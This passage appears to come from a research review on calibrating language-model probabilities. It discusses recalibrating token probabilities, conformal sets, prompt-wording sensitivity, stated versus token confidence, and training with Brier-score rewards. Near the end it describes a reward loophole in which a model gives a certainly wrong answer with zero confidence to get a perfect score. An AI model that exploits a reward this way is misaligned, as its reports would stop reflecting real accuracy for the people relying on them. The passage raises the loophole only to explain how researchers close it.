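The correction could reverse the model's choice because it uses all three probabilities. It had probably learned that when the model gives severe stress a probability near zero, the favourable regime is often more likely than the model's probability for it implies. The result therefore depends on measuring a probability of 0.00001 accurately, which is impossible if a service leaves the code for severe stress out of its list.

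The same scenario shows that the divergence can miss large relative errors in small probabilities. The corrected probability of severe stress was about nine times too high, but this barely affected the divergence because both values were tiny. For GPT-4.1-mini, the typical error on the test scenarios, measured in log ratios, was large enough to change the odds between two regimes by a factor of up to 16. A doctor worried about a rare complication would need the log-ratio measure because it is more sensitive to such errors.

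Repeating the same request more times wouldn't have helped much, because variation between the five repetitions accounted for only 1.8% of the squared log-ratio error for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.7% for GPT-4o-mini. The number of known cases had a modest effect. With 30 scenarios to learn from instead of 240, Dixon found mean errors of 0.045 and 0.040.

The experiment also tested whether uncertainty about words matches uncertainty about outcomes. The correlation between the entropy of the code probabilities and the entropy of the reference posterior was about −0.001 before correction and 0.74 after. The spread of a language model's uncorrected probabilities over several answers therefore doesn't necessarily reflect how uncertain the situation is.

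### Conformal sets

Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to the corrected distribution, which is still an estimate. The researcher computes the divergence between the corrected estimate and the reference posterior for each of 100 scenarios reserved for this step and not used to fit the correction. For a 90% guarantee, the radius $r$ is the 91st smallest of these divergences. The conformal set for a new scenario contains every distribution whose divergence from the corrected estimate is at most $r$.

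If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 100, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The set therefore contains the reference posterior with at least 90% probability. This holds even if the correction is poor, but the radius will be larger.

The radius was 0.137 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.092 for GPT-4o-mini, and Dixon found that the sets contained the reference posterior in 94 and 90 of the 100 test scenarios, respectively. Both results are consistent with the guarantee, but 100 scenarios are too few to test it precisely. If 90 of 100 sets succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

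However, the sets can be very wide. In the scenario where the corrected probability of the favourable regime was 0.805, a radius of 0.137 allows any probability from about 0.30 to 1. The set contains the right answer, but also distributions that would lead to opposite decisions.

The 90% is an average over scenarios, so the sets could fail much more often for one kind of scenario and less often for another. As with Venn-Abers prediction, the guarantee also no longer holds if new cases differ systematically from the old ones.

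### Rewording the prompt

A change of wording can move probability between phrases without changing the evidence. Dixon derives a limit on how much this can affect the grouped probabilities. Let $Q$ and $Q'$ be the model's distributions over phrases for two versions of a prompt. Their total variation distance, $\text{TV}(Q,Q')$, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of phrases. If the same outcome map applies to both and the matched mass is at least $m_0$ each time, the renormalised outcome probabilities $p$ and $p'$ satisfy

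$$\text{TV}(p,p') \leq \min\left\{1,\ \frac{2\,\text{TV}(Q,Q')}{m_0}\right\}$$

Grouping phrases into outcomes can't increase the distance between two distributions, because every group is itself a set of phrases. Renormalising divides by the total probability of the matched phrases, so it magnifies any difference when that total is small. It magnifies grouping errors in the same way. If the distance between the phrase distributions is 0.01, the outcome probabilities can differ by at most 0.02 when the matched phrases hold all the probability, but by up to 0.10 when they hold only 0.2.

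The bound depends on the distance between the phrase distributions, which has to be measured for each model and prompt because nobody can judge it by reading the prompts. Adding "not" may reverse the probabilities, while a long paraphrase may barely change them.

Dixon did this on 24 scenarios, measuring each one twice. A paraphrase passed if the resulting posterior diverged by no more than a margin fixed in advance. With GPT-4.1-mini, 93.8% of paraphrases passed, and with GPT-4o-mini, all of them did. When the prompt gave the same information but put the evidence before the definitions of the regimes, the rates fell to 70.8% and 81.3%.

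A measurement that always gave the same result would pass these tests perfectly, so Dixon also varied the information given to the models. Leaving out evidence raised the mean error by 0.173 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.200 for GPT-4o-mini. Removing the prior or the detailed definitions had no clear effect. The two scenarios that Dixon prints in full have the same prior, and if the others do too, the correction could have been fitted to that prior through the known cases. The test is therefore little evidence that the models would adjust correctly for a ward with a different base rate.

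In a further 12 scenarios per model, adding an irrelevant administrative sentence moved the raw code probabilities by a total variation distance of 0.047 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.072 for GPT-4o-mini. Replacing one piece of evidence with a contradictory one, chosen to change the posterior as much as possible, moved them by 0.174 and 0.258, respectively. After this replacement, the corrected posterior moved in the right direction 95.8% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini and every time for GPT-4o-mini. The models were clearly using the evidence, but the irrelevant sentence still had more than a quarter as much effect on their raw probabilities as the contradiction.

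Other models are less stable under rewording. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tried five wordings of one counting instruction on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. The original wording produced 14, two others produced 8, and two produced the correct answer, 10. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports that a minor rewording can also reverse a model's answer when the model compares two things.

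### Averaging over the order of the evidence

The order of the evidence affects a language model's forecast because the model receives information about each token's position. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on sequences of coin flips, where only the numbers of heads and tails should affect the forecast. A network without position information gave the same forecast whatever the order of the flips, while all four networks with position information gave slightly different forecasts when the same flips were reordered.

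In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers restarted the position numbers at the beginning of each example in the prompt. On a similar prediction task, this reduced the variance between different orders of the examples by a factor of about 21 and raised log loss slightly. On a task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised log loss from 0.12 to 0.66. Removing position information would therefore worsen predictions on tasks that depend on it.

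When the order carries no meaning, the user can instead run the prompt in several orders and average the probabilities. Suppose the outcome that happened gets a probability of 0.8 under one order and 0.4 under another. The log losses are 0.22 and 0.92, which average 0.57, while the average probability of 0.6 has a log loss of 0.51. Chlon and colleagues show that the loss of the averaged probability is never higher than the average loss of the single orders, though one of those orders may have a lower loss.

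The gain from averaging varies greatly across tasks and models. On 1,200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples reduced Qwen2.5-7B's log loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212. On 3,059 factual questions with 3 to 60 passages of evidence each, the gain was 0.104 per token for Qwen2.5-7B but 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B.

A hospital could reasonably average over orders for a nurse's list of unrelated findings, but not for a record of how a patient's blood pressure changed overnight, because shuffling that record would alter the evidence. The guarantees in *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) likewise apply only to evidence whose order isn't supposed to matter. A hospital that averages over orders also has to fit its correction to the averaged probabilities.

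### How far the experiment supports the theory

The strongest result is that a simple correction, fitted on one set of scenarios, recovered useful information about the posteriors of others. But those posteriors came from a program, not from observed market regimes. The prompt described the regimes in words and omitted the probabilities that the program used to weigh the evidence, so the correction was partly fitted to how this program converts words into numbers. If the program's figure for how often volatility rises in favourable markets were wrong, a better correction would reproduce that error more closely.

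The experiment also avoided the problem of grouping phrases. Each regime had exactly one code, so there was no need to add up the probabilities of different wordings or classify hedged answers. Asking the model to choose one code also invites a best guess, and Wagner and Abend would expect the probabilities of best guesses to be exaggerated.

The fitted affine map exaggerated differences between posteriors by a factor of at least 1.89 for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.85 for GPT-4o-mini. The map was not close to flat in any direction, which would help recovery, but the actual phrase log ratios were far from the fitted values. The typical gap was 7.6 for GPT-4.1-mini and 7.4 for GPT-4o-mini. A gap of 7.6 in a log ratio multiplies or divides the odds by about 2,000.

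With $d = 7.6$ and $c = 1.89$, the recovery bound is about 8, which would allow the odds to be wrong by a factor of roughly 3,000. The bound is correct but too loose to be useful here. The correction did much better than this on average because it isn't designed to identify each posterior exactly. When cases with similar phrase probabilities have different posteriors, the fit gives them a value in between. Dixon calls this kind of correction a predictive inverse, and distinguishes it from a structural inverse, which would recover every posterior exactly.

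Comparing individual scenarios confirms that the experiment didn't find a structural inverse. For both models, the smallest ratio of a difference in phrase log ratios to the corresponding difference in posteriors was effectively zero, so at least two scenarios in each set had different posteriors but almost the same code probabilities. Dixon therefore claims recovery on average for scenarios like those tested, not for every possible posterior.

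It is also unclear how much the language models improved on a trivial forecast. The simplest baseline would give every scenario the average reference posterior, about (0.39, 0.45, 0.16) in the 240 scenarios used for fitting. Its error would be about 0.29 if every posterior were nearly certain, and close to zero if they were all near the average. Dixon doesn't report this error. The corrected models probably beat the baseline, since they identified the most likely regime about 80% of the time, while the baseline would give the same regime the highest probability in every scenario.

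A forecast computed directly from the five pieces of evidence is a harder baseline to beat. Here it would match the reference posteriors exactly, because the program computed them the same way. Anyone who has such a program doesn't need the language model. The method is useful only if a correction fitted on cases with a trustworthy posterior also works on cases without one, such as notes that the program can't read.

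### A test on real outcomes

A constant forecast can be hard to beat. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of up to 16 biological experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. In one type of question, the hypothesis was that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. The answer came from a real experiment the model hadn't been shown.

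Half the hypotheses were true by design, and always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but neither had a significantly better Brier score than the constant forecast. The models wrote out these probabilities, so the result doesn't refute Dixon's method, but it shows why a test of that method should also compare its Brier score with a constant forecast's.

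Igoe and colleagues also measured whether models changed their forecasts by the right amount after each new result. They calculated the ratio of the change in log odds that the outcomes justified to the change that the model made. A ratio below 1 means that the model exaggerated, whereas in Dixon's map exaggeration gives a slope above 1. Every model they tested scored below 1. The open model Qwen3 without reasoning scored lowest, at 0.13, which means its updates were about eight times as large as the outcomes justified.

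A hospital using real outcomes would have to fit Dixon's correction differently, because it can see that a patient went to intensive care but not that the patient's probability of going there was 0.3. It would choose the slopes and shifts that minimise the log loss on the observed outcomes. One outcome carries much less information than a full posterior, so this fit needs more cases, especially when an outcome is rare.

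The conformal sets would also change, because nobody could check whether a set of distributions contains a patient's true posterior. The hospital could build sets of outcomes, such as "stays on the ward or goes to intensive care", and check how often they include what happened. These sets would help show which outcomes a doctor can't yet rule out, but they wouldn't confirm that a probability of 0.3 is correct.

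A test of the whole method should use prompts that allow several wordings of each outcome, and it should report the unmatched probability mass. The hospital should compare the corrected probabilities with the base rate, the uncorrected probabilities and an ordinary statistical model that uses the patient's measurements. It should also repeat the test with different wordings and orders. The notes must contain only what was known when the forecast was due. Dixon warns against including a later-confirmed diagnosis in an earlier triage record, which would make the forecast look better than it was.

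The researchers have to settle on the outcomes, the outcome map, the prompts, the model version, the form of the correction and the measures of success before examining the final test cases. If they change any of these choices after seeing the test results, they need new patients for the final test. All of a patient's records should go into the same part of the data, because otherwise the correction could be fitted to one note and tested on an almost identical one.

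## Asking the model to state a probability

A doctor can ask a model directly, "How likely is this patient to move to intensive care or die within 24 hours?", instead of working out a probability from the words the model might use. If the model writes "70%", that is a stated probability. It needs no outcome map, because the question names the event and the answer is already a number. This method also works with models that don't return log probabilities, such as GPT-6 Astra.

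### A stated number is also made of tokens

A model generates "70%" the same way it generates any other text, so the number itself has a token probability. That probability measures how likely the model is to write "70", not how likely the event is. Suppose a model gives "70" a probability of 0.4, "80" 0.3 and "20" 0.3. The most likely answer is 70%, but the mean is 58%, and someone who asks only once has a 30% chance of getting 20%.

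Anyone with access to the token probabilities can calculate a mean without repeating the question. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model's confidence begins with "0.", and a softmax over the ten possible next digits gives each digit $d$ a probability $P(d)$. The mean confidence is then

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

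The 0.05 places each digit in the middle of its range, so a 7 counts as 0.75. The result cannot be below 0.05 or above 0.95, so the formula would overstate the risk of a patient with a 1% chance of deteriorating.

A user without access to token probabilities can ask the model the same question several times and average its answers. Dai and colleagues compared single forecasts with averaged ones. Their single forecasts used a temperature of 0, at which a model always writes its most likely next token. For Qwen3-32B, averaging ten forecasts instead raised the AUROC from 0.661 to 0.700 and lowered the Brier score from 0.158 to 0.143.

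Averaging a model's replies can't remove an error they all share. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, gave GPT-4 five short medical cases 100 times each and asked for the probability of a disease before and after a test. In the pneumonia case, the middle half of its estimates before the test lay between 69% and 78%, about twice the reference range of 25% to 42%. The median estimate from 553 clinicians for the same case was 80%. On a basic statistics problem, however, GPT-4 gave the correct answer of 2%, while the clinicians' median was 95%.

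Models' stated probabilities also cluster on certain numbers. When Bentegeac and colleagues asked nine models how confident they were in their answers to medical examination questions, the models mostly replied with multiples of five above 80. Rounding to the nearest five points does little harm in the middle of the scale, where it adds at most 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. It matters more near the ends, where a risk of 2% becomes 0% and the log loss is infinite if the event happens. One possible remedy is to ask for several estimates with a weight for each. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compares this with asking for one number, including the effect on answers at the ends of the scale.

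The tendency to state high numbers is a bigger problem than rounding. GPT-3.5's median stated confidence was 100, although it answered only about 60% of the questions correctly.

### The case for asking "how likely?"

Wagner and Abend argue that, without a separately trained probability estimator, asking for a stated probability is the theoretically sound way to get event probabilities from a language model. They reason that the most accurate answer depends on the question. For the unseen coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best reply to "Heads or tails?" is always heads. But if the question is "How likely is heads?" and the reply is graded by the Brier score, where lower is better, answering 0.7 scores 0.21 on average and answering 1 scores 0.30, so the most accurate answer is the probability itself. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction because the model predicts a probability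 instead of an outcome.

A stated probability is accurate only if the model has a good estimate and reports it. Training on text doesn't ensure either. A base model learns which numbers people tend to write after such a question, which was Sune's objection to written forecasts. Reward from human raters could also teach a model to write numbers that sound confident. The argument therefore describes an ideal model. To get the same behavior from a real model, a developer would have to grade its stated probabilities against outcomes.

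Wagner and Abend don't claim that current models are good at second-order prediction, and they acknowledge that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated. They think the poor calibration comes from flaws in the model's knowledge or reasoning, which ordinary post-training can improve. Developers would have to change the training data or the training objective to remove a bias from the token probabilities, such as a preference for the word "heads". Wagner and Abend also suggest that a model could use its reasoning to build an explicit statistical model, such as a logistic regression, and report the resulting probability.

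Results for base models limit this argument. Nakkiran and colleagues found that agreement among a base model's sampled answers usually matched its accuracy, even though the model never stated a number and nobody had trained an estimator. So when the question is whether an answer is correct and the material resembles the training text, sampling can also give a calibrated probability. Wagner and Abend's account allows for this, because people who write answers to such questions often know the outcome.

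Their exception for a separate estimator also allows recalibration, because a correction fitted on cases with known outcomes is a small estimator that takes a token probability as input. A hospital willing to fit such a correction can use either the token probability or the model's stated probability as the input. The better choice depends on which carries more information about the outcome.

### Questions with an answer key

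*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence for stated probabilities. The researchers tested five post-trained models on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science questions from SciQ and the 817 questions about misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Token probabilities weren't available for most of the models, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer. They compared this share with the confidence the model wrote next to a single answer.

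GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated than the sampled share on three datasets. Its calibration error was 0.024 versus 0.078 on TriviaQA, 0.201 versus 0.219 on SciQ, and 0.350 versus 0.445 on TruthfulQA. The stated numbers were still far from calibrated on SciQ and TruthfulQA, but asking GPT-4 for four guesses with a probability for each reduced those errors to 0.056 and 0.198. Reasoning step by step before stating a number didn't help.

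Tian and colleagues also fitted a temperature to each set of confidences, which makes the comparison fairer. These are the Brier scores afterwards, where lower is better:

| | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.142 | 0.138 | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.345 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4 | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.362 | 0.227 |
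| Claude 1 | 0.117 | 0.160 | 0.195 | 0.247 | 0.335 | 0.204 |
| Claude 2 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.237 | 0.201 | 0.405 | 0.215 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.156 | 0.186 | 0.243 | 0.239 | 0.396 | 0.266 |

On TriviaQA, the sampled share was better for four of the five models. The stated numbers had their clearest advantage on TruthfulQA, probably because a model that has learned a popular misconception repeats it in all ten samples but can still state low confidence when asked. The scores aren't fully comparable, because the two methods sometimes produce different answers. The Claude models also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together cover 70% of the probability, which inflates agreement between samples and puts the sampled share at a disadvantage.

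Bentegeac and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their medical study. Each model chose a letter and then wrote its confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply, without reasoning first. For every model, the token probability of the letter separated right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence did. GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.87 with token probabilities and 0.70 with stated confidence, and Llama 3.1-70B had 0.84 and 0.58. For GPT-3.5, the best threshold for stated confidence let through 91% of the wrong answers.

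The two measures were closer in calibration. GPT-4o's Brier scores were 0.09 for the token probability and 0.10 for the stated confidence, and for some of the larger models the stated confidence had the lower calibration error. The design suits token probabilities because the model answers immediately with a single letter. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the confidence that newer models state.

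### Market records and forecasting questions

Dixon also found that the probabilities of the answer phrases were better than the probabilities the same model printed when asked, on a task closer to judging a situation than recalling a fact. The task used short commentaries compiled from US data on share prices, volatility, government bond yields and corporate credit. A model had to decide whether each one pointed to investors taking more risk over the next five trading days, less risk or a mixture, or whether the evidence was insufficient.

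On 200 test records, the most likely phrase was right 88.5% of the time, and the answer with the highest printed probability was right 81.5% of the time. The difference is 7 percentage points, or 14 records (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 12.6 points). Phrase probabilities also had a log loss 0.79 lower and a Brier score 0.144 lower. The large gap in log loss suggests that the model sometimes printed a very small probability for the right answer.

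Dixon judged the probabilities by labels that somebody had checked against written definitions and the record itself, not by what the market did in the following five days. The experiment therefore tests how well each set of probabilities agrees with a careful reader, and a model could do well on it without being able to forecast anything. Dixon concludes that asking for a printed probability discards information. That conclusion fits these records, but when a reader can settle the answer from the text, a confident best guess is usually correct.

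Dai and colleagues tested models on 1,614 yes-or-no questions about real events from Metaculus and Polymarket. The questions were resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. For three open models, they compared a stated forecast with a token probability. To get the token probability, they had the model write its reasoning and then answer "Yes" or "No", and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

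| | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token | ECE, stated | ECE, token | Brier, stated | Brier, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.655 | 0.656 | 0.119 | 0.265 | 0.157 | 0.265 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.661 | 0.664 | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.158 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.619 | 0.164 | 0.220 | 0.185 | 0.222 |

The stated forecasts and the token probabilities ranked the events about equally well, but the token probabilities were much worse calibrated. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the model's reasoning, which pushes the final word's probability towards 0 or 1. They recalibrated only the stated forecasts. Since the rankings were so similar, recalibrating the token probabilities as well might have removed most of the difference, so the table doesn't show that the token probabilities contained less information.

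Neither number was close to that of the average forecast of people on the two platforms, which had an AUROC of 0.958 and a Brier score of 0.061. Claude Sonnet 4's stated forecasts had an AUROC of 0.723, better than those of the three open models, but the token probabilities needed for the comparison aren't available for it.

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) compared stated confidence with token probabilities as measures of how models change their forecasts. They gave six small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, Metaculus questions with and without a relevant news item, in 1,613 pairs. They checked whether each model's confidence rose, fell or stayed the same when the human crowd's forecast did. The best model matched the crowd's direction 35% of the time with stated confidence and 34% with token probabilities.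 Another model matched the crowd 49% of the time when asked directly which way the forecast should move, up from 34% with its stated confidence.

This is weak evidence about token probabilities. Yuan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply, so the average depends heavily on how predictable the wording was. They also used the crowd's opinion as their standard, rather than what eventually happened.

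### What decides which route does better

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that researchers can reverse such a comparison without changing the answers. They had five open instruction-tuned models answer questions from four datasets and state their confidence in each answer. They then computed the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities after different prompts. One prompt contained only the question, and another was the one the model had originally answered, which also asked for its confidence.

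| | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token score after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token score after the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence ranked the answers better than the token score from the bare question, but worse than the token score from the original prompt. Changing the prompt clearly changed which of the two signals was better in eight of the 20 combinations of model and dataset on AUROC, and in eight on calibration error. The average calibration error of the token scores was nearly the same with both prompts, although the scores themselves were very different. They averaged 0.149 after the bare question, which was usually too low, and 0.732 after the original prompt, which was always too high.

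Most of the shift came from changing the instructions. The original prompt asks for a short guess, so the model is likely to begin with an answer such as "Paris". After a bare question, it might begin with "The capital of France is", which leaves little probability for "Paris" as the first word even if the model has high confidence in that answer. To measure a model's confidence in its answer, one should therefore use the token probability at the point in the response where the answer appears.

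Stated confidence has a similar weakness. Kim and Kang supplied an answer and let the model write only its confidence. That confidence changed with the wording of a correct answer, differed little between correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and was biased towards the model's own mistakes.

Whether the model reasons before answering explains much of the remaining conflict. The models in the medical study chose a letter immediately, while those in the forecasting study reasoned first. Reasoning harms a stated probability less than a token probability, because a chain of reasoning can end in "about 65%" as easily as in "Yes".

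Post-training often makes a model's answer probabilities less reliable but makes the model better at following a request for a number, so the type of model also matters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that either the answer probabilities or the stated probability can be well calibrated when the other is not, so each needs to be tested separately. In Gao and colleagues' study of hospital patients, neither was useful.

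Recalibration can also change which number does better, so the calibration error before recalibration is weak evidence of which one a hospital should use. A fair test would recalibrate both on the same cases with known outcomes and compare their Brier scores on new cases. The hospital could also combine the two in one logistic regression, with the log odds of each as a separate input and the weights fitted to the known outcomes.

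### Probability words

A model may answer "unlikely" instead of giving a number, and people differ about what probability that word stands for. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 such expressions. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

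The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and nearly all agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other expressions higher numbers than people do, including "unlikely" and "improbable". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. If a model writes that a transfer to intensive care is unlikely, a doctor may therefore picture a smaller risk than the model would state as a number. Petridis and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the gap was about two points wider for negative expressions than for positive ones.

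Another test checked whether each model uses probability words consistently. A model received a number, chose a word for it, and in a separate request turned that word back into a number. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25, and four models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Mistral-7B, had larger errors than that. A reader can infer almost nothing about the original number from the word one of those four models chooses.

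These tests used words on their own, but in a sentence their meaning can also depend on the claim. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models interpret the same expression as a higher probability when they treat the statement it describes as true. The effect was much larger in models than in people.

A hospital can recalibrate a model's "unlikely" without deciding what the word means, by collecting the past cases in which the model wrote it and counting how many of those patients deteriorated. Tian and colleagues did the equivalent for trivia and science questions. They had GPT-4 choose from a list of phrases that ran from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and first gave each phrase a number from a survey of 123 people. They then replaced that number with GPT-4's accuracy on separate questions where it had chosen the phrase. This reduced the calibration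 error on SciQ from 0.148 to 0.028, but did not improve it on TriviaQA, where the survey numbers had already worked well.

### Do the probabilities add up?

The probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to one. A user can check whether a model's stated probabilities do so without knowing any outcomes. The user asks in one conversation how likely a patient is to move to intensive care or die within 24 hours, and in another how likely the same patient is to do neither. Suppose the model states 0.7 and 0.5. The sum is 1.2, which is 0.2 too high, so at least one of the numbers is wrong by 0.1 or more.

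Such an error worsens the combined Brier score whether or not the event happens. If the two probabilities sum to $1+s$, subtracting $s/2$ from each lowers the score by $s^2/2$. Here the correction changes 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4. If the patient deteriorates, the score falls from 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 to 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. If not, it falls from 0.74 to 0.72.

The same two questions are necessary when using token probabilities. Dividing the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No" makes the two add up to one, so checking their sum within a single prompt can't reveal an inconsistency. A model biased towards the word "Yes" might give it 0.6 when the question is about deteriorating and 0.7 when it is about staying stable. After the correction, these imply a risk of 0.45. GPT-4o's marble probabilities failed a comparable check, because swapping the colours changed the probability of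 the larger group.

Petridis and colleagues ran a version of this test on words. If "likely" and "unlikely" are exact opposites, the percentages assigned to them should add up to 100. The models' averages added up to 95.7, compared with 85 for people. For "probable" and "improbable", the totals were 91.3 for the models and 84 for people. Some of the shortfall may come from what the words mean, since the words in each pair don't have to be exact opposites in ordinary English, whereas the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100.

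Bayes' rule provides a stricter test. The probability of a disease before a test is an average of its probabilities after a positive and after a negative result, weighted by how likely each result is:

$$P(Y) = P(+)\,P(Y \mid +) + P(-)\,P(Y \mid -)$$

The probability of disease before a test is a weighted average of the probabilities after a positive and a negative result, so it must lie between them. GPT-4's estimates did not meet this condition in the cardiac ischaemia case that Rodman and colleagues gave it. Its median estimate was 3% before the test, 69% after a positive result and 5% after a negative one, so a negative result raised the estimated risk. These are medians over 100 replies, so some single replies may have been coherent. The clinicians' medians of 10%, 70% and 5% met the condition, although the correct value after a positive result was only 2% to 11%.

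Stated probabilities can pass every coherence test and still be wrong. For example, a model that answers 50% to every question and to its negation is coherent, but its answers don't help a doctor decide which patient to see first.

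## Training models so that their probabilities refer to outcomes

Developers can change how a model is trained, which alters the network itself, unlike recalibration or better prompts. The meaning of the resulting probability then depends on what they train it to match. Researchers have used distributions calculated by a program and the outcomes of real questions as targets. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose rewriting the training text so that claims and facts look different.

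### Fine-tuning on known distributions

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tried to correct models' failure to sample at given odds. They fine-tuned 12 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and gpt-oss families, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Each training prompt asked for one random number from a named distribution with stated parameters. They used 24 families of distributions for training and kept 12 others for testing.

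Their soft-target method calculates what every next-token probability should be. Take a distribution that gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 10 a probability of 0.2 and 12 a probability of 0.3, and treat each digit as a token. The first digit should be "7" half the time and "1" half the time. After "1", the next digit should be "0" with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and "2" with probability 0.6. In general, after the digits $s$, the target for the next token $v$ is

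$$q(v \mid s) = \frac{\text{total probability of numbers that begin with } s \text{ and then } v}{\text{total probability of numbers that begin with } s}$$

Training then moves the model's probabilities towards these targets. In the hard-target method, a program draws numbers from the distribution, and the model learns from them one at a time with the ordinary log loss, so no such calculation is needed. One draw carries less information than a full set of targets, so this method took 1,988 training updates, compared with 189 for the other. When Baldelli and colleagues gave both methods the same number of updates, they found no statistically significant difference.

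To test the models, they drew 1,000 numbers per prompt, sorted them, and measured how far each was from the value expected at that rank. Fine-tuning reduced this error by a median factor of two to four, both on the new families and on new parameters for the old ones. One of the new distributions had four separate peaks, although none of the training distributions had more than one peak inside its range. Changing the original models' temperature was much less effective than fine-tuning. Even when the best temperature for each prompt was chosen after seeing the results, the smallest Qwen3 model was the only one whose original version beat both fine-tuned versions.

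Some of the improvement carried over to ordinary language. Baldelli and colleagues wrote 102 requests for random cities, animals, foods and similar things, and gave each one to the models 100 times. Qwen3-14B's share of distinct answers rose from 11% to 49% after soft-target training and to 36% after hard-target training. The share rose significantly in eight of the 12 models and fell in three small ones. When the models had to write medical multiple-choice questions and spread the correct answers evenly over the four letters, most models' answers became more evenly spread, but after soft-target training seven of them wrote fewer questions in a usable format.

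The training also substantially lowered scores on GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems. For eight of the 12 models, the original version had the best overall score on a set of five short benchmarks. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that practice in giving short answers without reasoning may have made the models reason less.

They use "calibration" to mean agreement with a requested distribution, and distinguish it from uncertainty about facts. When a prompt specifies a distribution, it contains everything needed to work out the right probabilities. A request for a random city has no correct distribution, so more varied answers aren't necessarily more accurate. A nurse's note doesn't state the patient's risk, so a model must estimate that risk before it can express the estimate. If it wrongly estimates a 40% risk as 10%, this training could at best make it answer "yes" 10% of the time. That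 might still be useful, because a doctor would no longer have to wonder whether a probability of 0.997 was an estimate or only a confident best guess. But the experiments didn't test whether models express their own estimates more faithfully after training.

The hard-target method would train a model toward event probabilities if the draws came from hospital records. A developer would pair each old note with "yes" or "no", according to what happened to the patient. The log loss would then be lowest when the model's probability of "yes" matched the frequency of the event among notes that the model can't distinguish. Training may not reach that minimum. The diabetes system *DIASENTINEL*, which its developers fine-tuned on one hospital's records, overstated the average risk by a factor of more than three before recalibration.

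### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Developers can also use outcomes to train the probabilities that a model states in its answers, which lets the model reason before it gives a number. The model writes a forecast $q$, and after the question resolves, its reward is the negative of the forecast's Brier score. If events like this one happen with probability $p$, the expected reward is highest at $q=p$, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. For example, if $p=0.7$, the expected reward is −0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 and −0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 or 0.9.

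A similar-looking reward can favor forecasts that differ from the forecaster's belief. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a belief of $p$ and a forecast of $q$ give an expected reward of $-p + (2p-1)q$. This increases with $q$ whenever $p$ is above one half, so the best forecast for a belief of 0.7 is 1.

Nobody has to know $p$ to use the Brier score. Each outcome is only a 0 or a 1, but over many questions the rewards push the forecast towards the frequency among questions that the model treats as alike. The reward also discourages variation in the number itself. If a model's forecasts for one question have mean $m$ and variance $v$, the expected Brier score is

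$$p(1-p) + (m-p)^2 + v$$

so it does best by writing the same number every time. At the optimum, the token "70" has a probability of 1 and the event has a probability of 0.7.

If the model must also choose an answer and state how confident it is in that answer, the Brier score alone has a loophole. The model can give an answer that is certainly wrong, state a confidence of zero, and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add one point for a correct answer. With honest confidence, an answer that has a probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

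$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

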